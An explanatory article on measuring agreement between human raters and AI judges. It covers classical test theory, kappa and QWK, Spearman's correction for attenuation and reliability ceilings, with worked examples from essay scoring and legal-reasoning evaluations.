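# How an AI can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other, and why that does not make it right

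## What agreement between raters measures

Inter-rater agreement is how closely people's scores match when they judge the same items separately. Examination boards compute it when two teachers mark the same essays, and AI developers compute it when several people grade a chatbot's answers. AI raters now do some of this grading. They are usually large language models (LLMs) that receive an item with instructions and return a score. Researchers mostly evaluate an AI rater by measuring how well its scores agree with people's. They then compare that result with human-human agreement, the agreement between two individual human raters on the same items.

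Suppose two teachers mark the same few hundred essays and their marks correlate at 0.50, on a scale where 1 means the marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. An AI marks the same essays, and its marks correlate at 0.57 with each teacher's, so it agrees with each teacher more than the teachers agree with each other. How this is possible and whether it makes the AI the better grader both depend on what the 0.50 measures.

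The teachers are invented, but their 0.50 is realistic. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) examined ELLIPSE, a public collection of essays by learners of English. Two raters from a pool of 26 scored each essay on six traits, and their agreement averaged 0.501 on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure similar to correlation. The average was 0.754 in ASAP, an older collection of essays that researchers often use to test scoring software. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), three people rated answers to cultural questions for task quality, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.474.

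### A rating as true score plus random error

The standard account of such figures comes from classical test theory, the statistics of examination marks and psychological tests. *True scores* (Borsboom, 2009) traces it to September 1888, when Francis Ysidro Edgeworth suggested to a meeting of the British Association in Bath that the theory of errors, then used mainly in physics and astronomy, could also apply to mental test scores. Edgeworth's main example was the marking of student essays. He wanted to know how far a candidate's result depended on which of several equally competent examiners happened to mark the script.

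In the model, the rating X that rater j gives to item i is a sum of two parts:

X_ij = T_i + e_ij

T_i is the item's true score, the average score it would get from all the raters who might have rated it. The remainder, e_ij, is random error from causes such as fatigue, a misreading, mood or personal taste. The model assumes that errors average to zero, that they are unrelated to true scores, and that one rater's errors are unrelated to another's.

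The first two assumptions are easy to accept. If the true score is an average over all possible raters, then departures from it must average out to zero on every item, good or bad. Borsboom opens the chapter with Philip Levy's 1969 remark that "nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory", and for this part of the model the remark is fair. But the assumption that different raters err independently can be false. Two teachers from the same department may both mark down essays in the first person when most of their colleagues don't mind them, so both will err in the same direction on the same essays.

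Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores (variance being the average squared distance from the mean). For a single rater it has the symbol ρ1:

ρ1 = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the true scores have a variance of 0.5 and each teacher's errors also have a variance of 0.5, then ρ1 is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50. ρk is the same ratio for a panel mean, the average of k raters' scores for an item. It is higher than ρ1 because averaging partly cancels unrelated errors. As the panel grows, its mean approaches a fixed value, the consensus, which under this model is the true score.

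The correlation between two raters lets us compute ρ1 even though nobody can observe a true score. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. The first teacher's marks are T + e1 and the second's are T + e2. Their covariance is the sum of four covariances: T with itself, T with e2, e1 with T, and e1 with e2. The last three are zero by assumption, which leaves the variance of T, 0.5. Each teacher's marks have a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so their standard deviation is also 1.0. The correlation is therefore 0.5 / (1.0 × 1.0) = 0.50, which is the reliability of one teacher. Uto's appendix shows in general that the correlation between two raters with equal error variance is ρ1.

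If two teachers are not equally reliable, the correlation between their scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A careful teacher with error variance 0.25 has a reliability of 0.67, a careless one with error variance 1.0 has a reliability of 0.33, and their scores correlate at 0.47. That is only slightly below the figure for two middling teachers, so no one can tell from the correlation alone that one teacher makes most of the errors, or which one.

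Reliability also depends on the essays as much as on the people who mark them. If the teachers' error variance stays at 0.5 but the essays come from one strong class, whose true scores have a variance of only 0.1, ρ1 drops to 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17, even though the teachers mark no worse than before. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect in a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the yes/no entries of a checklist rank a set of answers. With a simulated judge's error rate fixed at 4.72% of its verdicts, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. On a real set of short science answers, the AI judge's verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 from error-free verdicts. So a low human-human figure can mean careless raters or items that are nearly alike. The photographs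 in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which people rated for how safe a place looked, have an estimated ρ1 of 0.138. Two people looking at the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average, which is a lot, but the 0.138 also depends on how much the places themselves varied.

The definition of a "true score" above refers only to raters and the scores they would give, not to real quality. The name is easy to misread, and some teaching material encourages the misreading. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, for example, describes a measurement as true ability plus random error. The online textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory* is more careful, and treats the true score as a property of the measurement procedure that can be highly consistent while the test measures the wrong attribute. If every teacher in the pool gives half a point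 extra for neat handwriting, the half point doesn't count as error, because it doesn't vary from teacher to teacher. It becomes part of the true score of every neatly written essay, and under the model, a grader who left it out would be in error.

Validity is the degree to which scores reflect the quality the raters set out to measure and support how people use them. Reliability can be high while validity is low, for example if teachers agreed closely about handwriting and their school treated their marks as a measure of reasoning.

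### The measures and what each leaves out

Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the choice of measure can change how well the same two raters appear to agree. If one grader gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a second, who is always one point harsher, gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their correlation is a perfect 1 because the order of the essays and the gaps between them are the same. Yet the graders never give the same mark. A committee that only wants to pick the best essay could use either grader, but a pupil who needs a 3 to pass could fail under the harsher one.

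| Measure | What it records | Value for these two graders | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Share of items with identical scores | 0% | Agreement by luck; the size of the misses |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line | 1.00 | Differences in severity and in the spread of marks |
| Spearman correlation | How closely the two rankings match | 1.00 | Severity, spread, and the distances between items |
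| Cohen's kappa | Identical labels beyond what chance would produce | −0.23 | The size of the misses |
| QWK | Closeness of ordered scores beyond chance, with large gaps penalised most | 0.71 | How many scores match exactly |
| Intraclass correlation (one-way, single rater) | Share of variance that lies between items | 0.74 | Whether severity or random error causes the disagreement |

Percentage agreement flatters raters when one label is very common. Two reviewers who each accept 90% of papers at random, without reading them, will still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

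κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The two reviewers have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge and human annotators labelled whether chatbot responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with the humans on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and pairs of humans agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54% of the labels in both comparisons.

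The chance term in kappa depends on how it is computed. The documentation of GATE, a text-processing toolkit, describes two methods. Cohen's uses each annotator's own label frequencies, while Siegel and Castellan's assumes that all annotators share the same ones. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen complained that researchers rarely report which method they used. They added that kappa becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in estimated chance agreement once that estimate passes about 0.5.

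Plain kappa also treats a miss by one level and a miss by four as equally bad, which makes little sense for grades. QWK penalises each miss by the square of its size. Uto uses an approximation that makes its relation to the correlation r visible:

QWK ≈ r × 2σ1σ2 / (σ1² + σ2² + (μ1 − μ2)²)

μ1 and μ2 are the two raters' average marks, and σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of their marks. The fraction is 1 if the raters have the same average and spread, and smaller otherwise. For the two graders above, r is 1, both variances are 1.25 and the averages differ by one point, so QWK is 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71. QWK can be fairly high even when exact agreement is modest. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an AI judge matched a five-expert panel's score for structure, on a five-level scale, in only 66.7% of 135 examples, yet its QWK was 0.84. Only two of the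 135 scores differed from the panel's by more than one level.

Pearson's correlation reflects the size of the gaps between scores, while Spearman's uses only their order. If one grader gives four items 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10, the rankings match perfectly, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but Pearson's is 0.89. Both are informative only when scores vary between items. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI judge and 16 human experts gave scores that clustered near the top of the scale. That left little variance for comparing ranks, though the judge was within one point of the experts' mean on most observations.

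The intraclass correlation is the usual estimate of reliability. It splits the variance of the ratings into a part between items and a part within items. One version estimates ρ1, the reliability of a single rater, and another estimates ρk, the reliability of the average of k raters. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the averaged version because its target is a mean of several people's ratings. The two versions can differ widely on the same data, so a value is hard to interpret without the number of raters it applies to. The one-way form, which suits data that don't record which rater gave which score, counts a constant difference in severity as error. The harsher grader in the table therefore lowers the intraclass correlation to 0.74, while the Pearson correlation stays at 1.

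### The belief in a human ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that how often people agree on labels limits how well a machine can do. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) disputes the strict form of this belief, which is that agreement between a system and an annotator cannot be higher than agreement between two annotators.

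They found the claim in more than a dozen papers, including an earlier one by Richie and some in prominent journals. It also appeared in machine learning lectures at the universities of Pittsburgh and Edinburgh and the City University of New York, and in slides by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, who wrote a well-known textbook on language processing. The claim has also cost people money. In 2015 Felix Hill and two colleagues built SimLex-999, a new set of human judgements of how similar words are. They did so partly because software had already reached what they called the "inter-annotator agreement ceiling" on the older sets, which on that view could no longer measure improvement.

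The origin of the belief is unclear. Boguslav and Cohen collected six explicit statements of it, none of which cited a source, and a professional literature search service they used couldn't find one either. The statements also make different claims. Resnik and Lin wrote of a limit on "our ability to measure automated performance", whereas Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim wrote of upper bounds "on the accuracy of any classifier". On a milder reading, low agreement between humans only predicts that machines will do badly, but Richie and colleagues think most writers mean a strict limit.

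At least one team tested whether agreement between raters sets a ceiling on how well software can agree with them. For *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) had 83 native speakers label over 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. They trained software on growing portions of the labels and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and, in the version they chose, penalises larger disagreements more. On the Polish tweets, the software improved until it had seen about 150,000 of them, then levelled off at 0.536, just below the 0.571 between humans. On the English tweets, it had reached 0.516 and was still improving, compared with 0.613 between humans. A ceiling would produce both patterns, and the team judged that labelling more than 200,000 Polish tweets had been overkill.

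Agreement between humans is still the usual standard for judging AI raters. Uto notes that studies of essay scoring have often treated human-human QWK as the ceiling. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses human agreement as a target instead, and counts an AI judge as human-like if its average kappa with people falls within one standard deviation of the human average, 0.801. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* expresses an AI-human correlation of 0.418 as 88% of the human-human level, which treats the human level as a perfect score. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) surveys AI judges and concludes that, on subjective tasks, well-prompted ones are "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling", although a level that judges can exceed is not really a ceiling.

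## The correction for attenuation and the ceiling it implies

Random error in a set of scores lowers their correlation with anything else. Statisticians call this attenuation, and the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904. Suppose one teacher marks a set of essays for grammar, another marks them for argument, and the two sets of marks correlate at 0.48. Grammar and argument may be only moderately related, or they may be closely related and the teachers' errors hide it. We can use Spearman's formula to tell these possibilities apart if we know how reliable each teacher is. The same formula estimates how much of an AI rater's disagreement with human raters comes from the humans' random error. It also gives the highest correlation that an AI can reach without sharing that error.

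### Spearman's formula

The grammar marks are X = T + e and the argument marks are A = U + d, where T and U are the true scores for grammar and argument, and e and d are random errors. As before, the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other.

As when two teachers mark one quality, every covariance that involves an error is zero, so the marks have the same covariance as the true scores.

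Random error does change the standard deviations. The reliability of the grammar marks, ρX, is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Taking square roots and rearranging gives:

standard deviation of X = standard deviation of T / √ρX

Since ρX is below 1, the marks are more spread out than the true scores. The same holds for A and U, with reliability ρA.

A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The marks and the true scores have the same covariance, but the marks have larger standard deviations, so their correlation is smaller:

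r(X, A) = r(T, U) × √(ρX × ρA)

If the true scores correlate at 0.80 and the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.72, the marks correlate at less than 0.80. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is 0.60, so the correlation between the marks is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Correcting for attenuation reverses this by dividing 0.48 by 0.60 to recover 0.80. If both teachers mark the same quality, T and U are identical and r(T, U) is 1. The marks then correlate at the square root of the product of the reliabilities, which is the correlation given earlier for two teachers who are not equally careful.

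### Correcting for the raters' error alone, or for both sides

Now let A be an AI's score for an essay. U is then the average score the AI would give that essay over many runs, and d is the variation from run to run, which arises because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random.

The first option is to correct only for the raters' error:

r(A, T) = r(A, X) / √ρX

The result estimates how closely the AI's actual scores follow the raters' true scores. In the opening example, the AI's scores correlated at 0.57 with each teacher's, and the teachers' reliability was 0.50. Dividing 0.57 by √0.50, or 0.71, gives 0.81.

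The other option is to correct for the AI's run-to-run variation too, by dividing by √(ρX × ρA). If two runs of the AI correlate at 0.90, the result is 0.57 / √(0.50 × 0.90) = 0.85. This estimates the correlation between the true scores and the AI's scores averaged over an unlimited number of runs. A school that plans to run the AI once per essay needs the 0.81, because the variation between runs will affect its pupils' marks. The 0.85 is useful to a developer who wants to know how much averaging could raise the correlation.

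Some AI raters give an essay the same score on every run, so their reliability across runs is 1 and the two corrections give the same answer. But a program that graded essays by counting their words would also have a reliability of 1 in this sense. Zhu points out that repeated runs of one prompt measure only the randomness in how the AI generates its answer, and that its scores may still depend on the wording of the instructions. If an AI gives one essay a point too little on every run, that error is part of U and lowers the correlation between U and T.

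A more useful figure for comparing an AI with people is the share of the variance in its scores explained by the raters' true scores. This is the square of the correlation after correcting for the raters' error alone. In the example, it is 0.65 for the AI and 0.50 for a teacher.

Sometimes the correction applies only to the human data. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how questionnaire scales correlate in people's answers and in LLMs' answers. It corrects the human correlations for attenuation but not the LLMs', on the grounds that an LLM has no counterpart to the measurement error in a person's answers.

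### The highest correlation an AI can reach

Suppose an AI gives every essay exactly its true score, so that r(A, T) is 1. The formula then reduces to:

highest correlation = √ρX

With ρ1 = 0.50, this perfect AI correlates at √0.50 = 0.71 with one teacher. It can't do better, because the teacher's marks contain errors that have nothing to do with the essays. Two teachers correlate at only 0.50 with each other because each teacher's errors multiply the correlation by 0.71, and 0.71 × 0.71 is 0.50. The perfect AI makes no errors, so the reduction applies only once. The correlation between two human raters is therefore not a ceiling for an AI.

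Against a panel mean, the ceiling is √ρk, which is higher because averaging cancels part of the error. The average of k raters' scores has the same true-score variance as a single rater's scores, but its error variance is k times smaller. Putting that into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

ρk = k × ρ1 / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ1)

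For three teachers with ρ1 = 0.50, ρ3 is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the ceiling is √0.75 = 0.87. The table gives more values, including some for much noisier raters.

| Raters in the panel | Reliability if ρ1 = 0.50 | Ceiling | Reliability if ρ1 = 0.09 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
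| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

It takes ten of the noisier raters to match one of the teachers. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, in which people rated how safe places looked in photographs, falls between these two cases. Its ceiling rises from about 0.37 with one rating per photograph to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

Real ratings can follow the formula closely. *SCRIBE* (2026) collected human judgements of meaning and estimated that their mean would reach a reliability of 0.90 with about 14 raters per item for items out of context and 25 to 29 for items in context. Those numbers imply a ρ1 of 0.39 out of context and 0.24 to 0.26 in context. The formula then predicts that the means of two separate groups of four raters should correlate at 0.72 out of context and 0.55 to 0.59 in context. The observed correlations were 0.73 out of context, and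 0.59 and 0.56 in context.

Uto tested the ceiling by simulation. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 essays with known true scores from 0 to 10, and two raters whose marks contained random error. When the raters were very accurate, the QWK between them (0.985) was almost as high as the QWK between the true scores and the raters' rounded average mark (0.990). With the noisiest raters, human-human QWK fell to 0.482, but the QWK between the true scores and the rounded average was still 0.797, and the formula predicted 0.806. Human-human agreement therefore approximates the ceiling only when raters hardly disagree.

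The same pattern appears in the two essay collections from the previous section. Human-human QWK averages 0.754 in ASAP, and Uto estimates the ceiling against the two raters' combined score at 0.926. In ELLIPSE, the figures are 0.501 and 0.816. Both ceilings are for QWK, so an AI can reach them only if its scores also have the same average and spread as the human scores.

The ceiling applies to an AI whose errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. An AI that shares some of their errors can exceed it. An AI can also exceed the estimated ceiling by chance when there are few items, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* notes.

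### Ceilings that are too low

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, but a common mistake is to use the reliability itself. The reliability ρk is the expected correlation between the means of two separate panels of k raters, and both means contain error. The ceiling is the correlation between one panel's mean and a perfect predictor, so only the panel's mean contains error. Since the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, leaving it out always makes the ceiling too low and the AI's score look closer to the maximum than it is.

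A related mistake is to treat a split-half correlation as the reliability of the full panel. Researchers calculate this correlation by dividing the raters at random into two halves, averaging the scores within each half, and correlating the two sets of averages. The result describes a panel half the size of the real one. To get the full panel's reliability, they have to apply the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2, which turns a split-half correlation r into 2r / (1 + r). They then take the square root to get the ceiling.

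*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* applies both the Spearman-Brown formula and the square root. Its split-half correlation, averaged over 2,000 random divisions of the raters, was 0.356. The Spearman-Brown formula raises this to 0.525, and the square root of that is 0.725, although the paper gives the ceiling as 0.737. The AI system's safety classes correlated at 0.262 with the average ratings, which is about 36% of 0.725. Dividing by 0.525 instead would give 50%, and dividing by 0.356 would give 74%.

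In the same study, a second system that was 44% better on the benchmark used for development did no better against the local ratings (0.250). The two systems' outputs correlated with each other at only 0.155, and the paper suggests that something outside the models limited both. Random error in the ratings can't explain this, because it multiplies every system's correlation by the same factor. If the second system had followed the true scores 44% more closely, its correlation with the noisy ratings should also have been 44% higher, apart from chance. After correction, both systems' correlations are still only about 0.35.

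*SCRIBE* and the study of physical descriptions also take the square root. An appendix to the latter makes an easy slip by calling the reliability of the averaged ratings "a natural upper bound" on a model's correlation, but the equation that follows and the main text both include the root.

*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) appears to leave the square root out of the calculation. The paper tests how well AI models predict people's ratings of the emotional effect of pictures. For a set of AI-generated images, each rated by 50 to 70 people, it gives a human ceiling of 0.69 for arousal and describes this as the correlation between two halves of the rater pool. The best model overall correlated at 0.39 with the average human rating, which the paper reports as 56% of human agreement, or 0.39 / 0.69.

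If 0.69 is the correlation between the halves, the full panel's reliability is 0.82, the ceiling is 0.90, and the model reached 43% of it. If 0.69 already describes the full panel, the ceiling is 0.83 and the model reached 47%. Both percentages are below 56%, which strengthens the paper's conclusion that models are poor at judging arousal. Omitting the square root makes almost no difference for disgust, where the human figure is 0.98 and its square root is 0.99. It matters most for qualities that people find hard to rate consistently, which are also the ones for which a ceiling is most useful.

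The 0.69 is still a fair measure of how well one group of people predicts another group's ratings. Comparing an AI with people differs from comparing it with the ceiling, and the two are easy to confuse after a correction. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes them. In its data, 80 raters scored the same 140 items for fluency. Their mean has a reliability of 0.979, so the ceiling is 0.99. A single rater, with a reliability of 0.371, should correlate with that mean at √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60, and the measured figure was 0.62. The paper's automated scorer has a corrected correlation of 0.83, but the paper warns against treating this as the human level, which is 0.60 to 0.62.

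### A worked case from legal reasoning

The correction can change what a low correlation seems to mean. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court decides in four steps whether the state interfered with someone's expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's analyses with the Court's own and scored each step from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, or 0 if it was missing. They graded 60 analyses from 22 cases, and three AI judges scored analyses by the same rules.

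For comprehensiveness, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09 among the students and 0.41 among the AI judges. The judges' correlations with the average of the three students were 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues concluded that the judges were consistent with a pattern that AI models share, not with human judgement. They summarised this as "reliability is not validity" and warned against replacing human graders with an AI judge.

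All of these figures concern comprehensiveness, so they can go into one calculation. If we treat the students' alpha as ρ1, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three students a reliability of 0.27 / 1.18 = 0.23. The ceiling is √0.23, or about 0.48, and even an AI that gave every analysis its true score would not have been expected to correlate with the students' average more strongly than that. Dividing the judges' correlations by 0.48 gives 0.33, 0.50 and 0.69.

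Noise in the students' scores may therefore explain much of the judges' shortfall. The 0.23 is also the correlation we would expect between this panel and a second panel of three similar students. DeepSeek's judge did about that well, and GPT-5.5 did better. So the low correlations are only weak evidence that the judges follow a pattern of their own, though Claude Opus 4.7's correlation still looks poor after the correction.

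The ceiling of 0.48 is a rough estimate. Krippendorff's alpha is lower when some students are stricter than others, but a correlation with the students' average is mostly unaffected by this. The correlations may also use scores averaged over the four steps, which would cancel more of the students' error. Both effects would make the real ceiling higher than 0.48 and the corrected values lower.

Raina and colleagues regard the students' agreement as strong despite the low alpha. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all their scores were 4s and 5s, and a chance-corrected measure gives little credit for agreement when scores vary so little. This explanation is reasonable, but the judges' correlations come from the same analyses and are affected by the same lack of variety. If that explains the students' low agreement with each other, it should also explain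 the judges' low agreement with the students.

The contrast between consistent judges and inconsistent students is also less clear for conciseness. The students' alpha was 0.11 and the judges' was 0.08, so the judges agreed with each other no more than the students did. The judges' correlations with the students' average were between 0.23 and 0.28, below the ceiling of about 0.52.

None of this shows that the AI judges were good, because the students' scores are too noisy to settle the question. With a ρ1 of 0.09, it would take ten students to bring the reliability of their average to 0.50. A set of analyses that varied more in quality would also help.

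### Why corrected values are unstable

Correcting for attenuation can push a correlation above 1, the maximum for a real correlation. Suppose we correct the judges' comprehensiveness results on both sides, using the judges' alpha of 0.41 as the reliability of one judge. We then divide by √(0.41 × 0.23), or about 0.31, and GPT-5.5's correlation rises from 0.33 to 1.08.

A corrected correlation can exceed 1 because the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated separately and need not be consistent with each other. If the estimated reliability is too low, the divisor is too small and the corrected value is too high. The formula's assumptions can also be wrong. If an AI makes some of the same errors as the raters, those errors raise its correlation with them, and the formula then corrects for a loss that partly didn't happen. Rounding the result down to 1 and reporting perfect agreement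 would hide both problems.

Errors in the estimated reliability matter most when the reliability is low. Suppose two teachers mark 60 essays and their marks correlate at 0.30. The usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.52, so the ceiling on an AI's correlation with one teacher could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.72. An AI whose marks correlate at 0.25 with a teacher's might be at the ceiling or at about a third of it. With 1,000 essays and the same correlation between teachers, the ceiling would lie between about 0.49 and 0.60.

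*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. The typical split-half correlation of those averages was 0.049, which the Spearman-Brown formula raises to 0.093, giving a ceiling of about 0.30. But the interval reported for the split-half correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which gives ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40. A judge that correlated at 0.20 with the workers' ratings would have a corrected correlation of 1.4 with the lowest ceiling and 0.5 with the highest. The paper therefore presents the 0.30 as context that depends on its assumptions, not as a limit on every judge.

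The ceiling also depends on the unit of analysis, so a ceiling calculated for one level of averaging is a poor guide to the ceiling at another. In the same study, the estimated reliability for families of occupations, rather than single occupations, was 0.731, which would put the ceiling at about 0.85.

A reliability estimate can also be too low for systematic reasons. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* estimates the reliability of people's questionnaire answers with Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how consistently they answer the questions on one scale. When it repeated its correction on 16 shorter subscales, some of the alphas were too low. Dividing by them raised the human correlations too far, which changed how the LLMs' correlations compared with the human ones.

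Even when the reliabilities are known exactly, a corrected correlation depends on how much the items differ. In the strong class from the previous section, the variance of the true scores was 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the teachers' reliability fell to 0.17. This lowers the ceiling on correlation with one teacher from 0.71 to 0.41. If the AI that correlated at 0.57 with each teacher has an error variance of 0.27, and that variance stays the same for the strong class, its correlation with a teacher falls to 0.21. Dividing 0.21 by 0.41 gives a corrected correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.81 for the original essays.

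When the essays are more alike, the AI's corrected correlation falls even if it grades exactly as well as before. The correction removes the effect of the teachers' errors, but the AI's own errors are now large compared with the small differences between the essays. Psychometricians call this range restriction. Because of it, a corrected correlation from one set of items can't simply be applied to another, and the corrected correlations of two AI raters tested on different sets aren't comparable.

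In Zhu's experiments with KR-20, from the previous section, an AI judge's verdicts gave almost the same value as error-free ones, which shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the scorer from that of the items. More varied answers can also hide a judge's extra errors. In the simulations, a judge that got 10% of its verdicts wrong had a KR-20 of 0.451, while one that got 20% wrong had 0.457, because the second judge's set of answers varied more.

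The match between the real judge and the error-free verdicts was partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent, they would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But they clustered in certain questions and answers, which brought the coefficient back up to 0.522, because repeated errors within one answer affect KR-20 in the same way as a real difference between answers. High reliability can therefore come from correlated errors as well as from accuracy.

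KR-20 measures the consistency of checklist entries, not of raters, so it can't be used as a rater's reliability in the attenuation formula. But the same problem affects any reliability that is a share of variance. Zhu criticises a 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues for concluding that a model is unfit to judge if its reliability is under 0.7, since the same model's reliability could be above or below 0.7 depending on which answers it scored. Zhu recommends that, alongside any reliability, researchers report how much the items vary and the value that error-free scores would give on the same items.

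## One rater or the panel mean: choosing the human figure to compare with

A school that wants an AI to take over from one of its teachers only needs one that marks at least as well as that teacher. The reliability ceiling is the wrong comparison, because it describes a grader with no random error. The school needs a figure for an ordinary teacher, which depends on whether the teacher is compared with one colleague or with an average of several. Two teachers might correlate at 0.50 with each other, while each correlates at 0.61 with the average of three colleagues. If the school measures the AI's correlation with an average and compares the result with the 0.50, it may replace the teacher with a worse marker.

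### Four reference values

The attenuation formula gives all the values that studies tend to mix up. Each side of a comparison contributes a factor of the square root of its reliability. This factor is √ρ1 for a single rater, √ρk for the mean of k raters, and 1 for a perfect predictor.

| Comparison | Formula | Value for ρ1 = 0.50 and k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another rater | ρ1 | 0.50 |
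| One rater with the mean of k other raters | √(ρ1 × ρk) | 0.61 |
| A perfect predictor with one rater | √ρ1 | 0.71 |
| A perfect predictor with the mean of k raters | √ρk | 0.87 |

The 0.71, or √ρ1, is also how closely a single teacher's marks follow the true scores, because a perfect predictor's scores are the true scores. An AI's scores have to follow the true scores more closely than that for it to be a better grader than a teacher, in the sense of being closer to the consensus.

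### How a worse grader can seem to win

Suppose an AI's scores correlate with the true scores at 0.60 and a teacher's marks at 0.71, so the AI is the worse grader. Multiplying these correlations by √ρ1 or √ρk gives the correlations that a study would find. The table also includes the AI from the opening example.

| Grader | With the true scores | With one teacher | With the mean of three teachers |
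|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker AI | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| A teacher outside the panel | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| The AI from the opening example | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Each column ranks the three graders correctly, but comparing figures across columns is a mistake. If a study reports that the weaker AI correlates at 0.52 with the human scores and that humans correlate at 0.50 with each other, both numbers are correct, but the AI seems to have beaten the teachers. The AI's figure is higher because it was compared with the panel mean, where averaging has removed much of the teachers' error. The teachers' figure compares two individual teachers, whose marks both contain their full error. When the comparison is the same for both, the AI does worse than a teacher. It correlates at 0.42 with a single teacher, where another teacher correlates at 0.50, and at 0.52 with the panel mean, where a teacher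 correlates at 0.61.

An AI's correlation with the panel mean is its correlation with the true scores times √ρk, so it exceeds the human-human figure whenever the AI's correlation with the true scores exceeds ρ1 / √ρk. In the example, that threshold is 0.58, when it should be 0.71, a single rater's correlation with the true scores. Noisier raters and larger panels widen the gap. With a ρ1 of 0.09, like the law students' in the previous section, a single rater's scores correlate at 0.30 with the true scores, but an AI compared with the mean of ten such raters would exceed the human-human figure with a correlation of only 0.13.

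### The human-like value in essay scoring

Research on essay scoring is prone to this mistake. The standard collections have two human marks per essay, the software predicts their average or sum, and researchers often judge the result against the agreement between the two humans. Uto therefore derives a separate figure for software that is exactly as good as one rater. The derivation assumes that the software's score is the true score plus a random error with the same variance as a rater's error and unrelated to it. Such software would correlate with the human average at √(ρ1 × ρk). Uto calls this the "human-like ceiling" and √ρk the "theoretical ceiling". Software can exceed the human-like ceiling by making smaller errors than a person does, so "human-like value" is a better name.

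Uto's simulation, from the previous section, covered five levels of rater error. The true scores had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and each row below is an average over 100 simulated sets of essays.

| Standard deviation of a rater's error | Human-human QWK | Human-like value | Theoretical ceiling | Measured QWK of the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
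| 0.50 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| 1.00 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| 2.00 | 0.683 | 0.749 | 0.901 | 0.890 |
| 3.00 | 0.482 | 0.563 | 0.806 | 0.797 |

With the noisiest raters, software as good as one person would score 0.563 against the panel's average, so it would seem to beat the human raters, who score 0.482 against each other.

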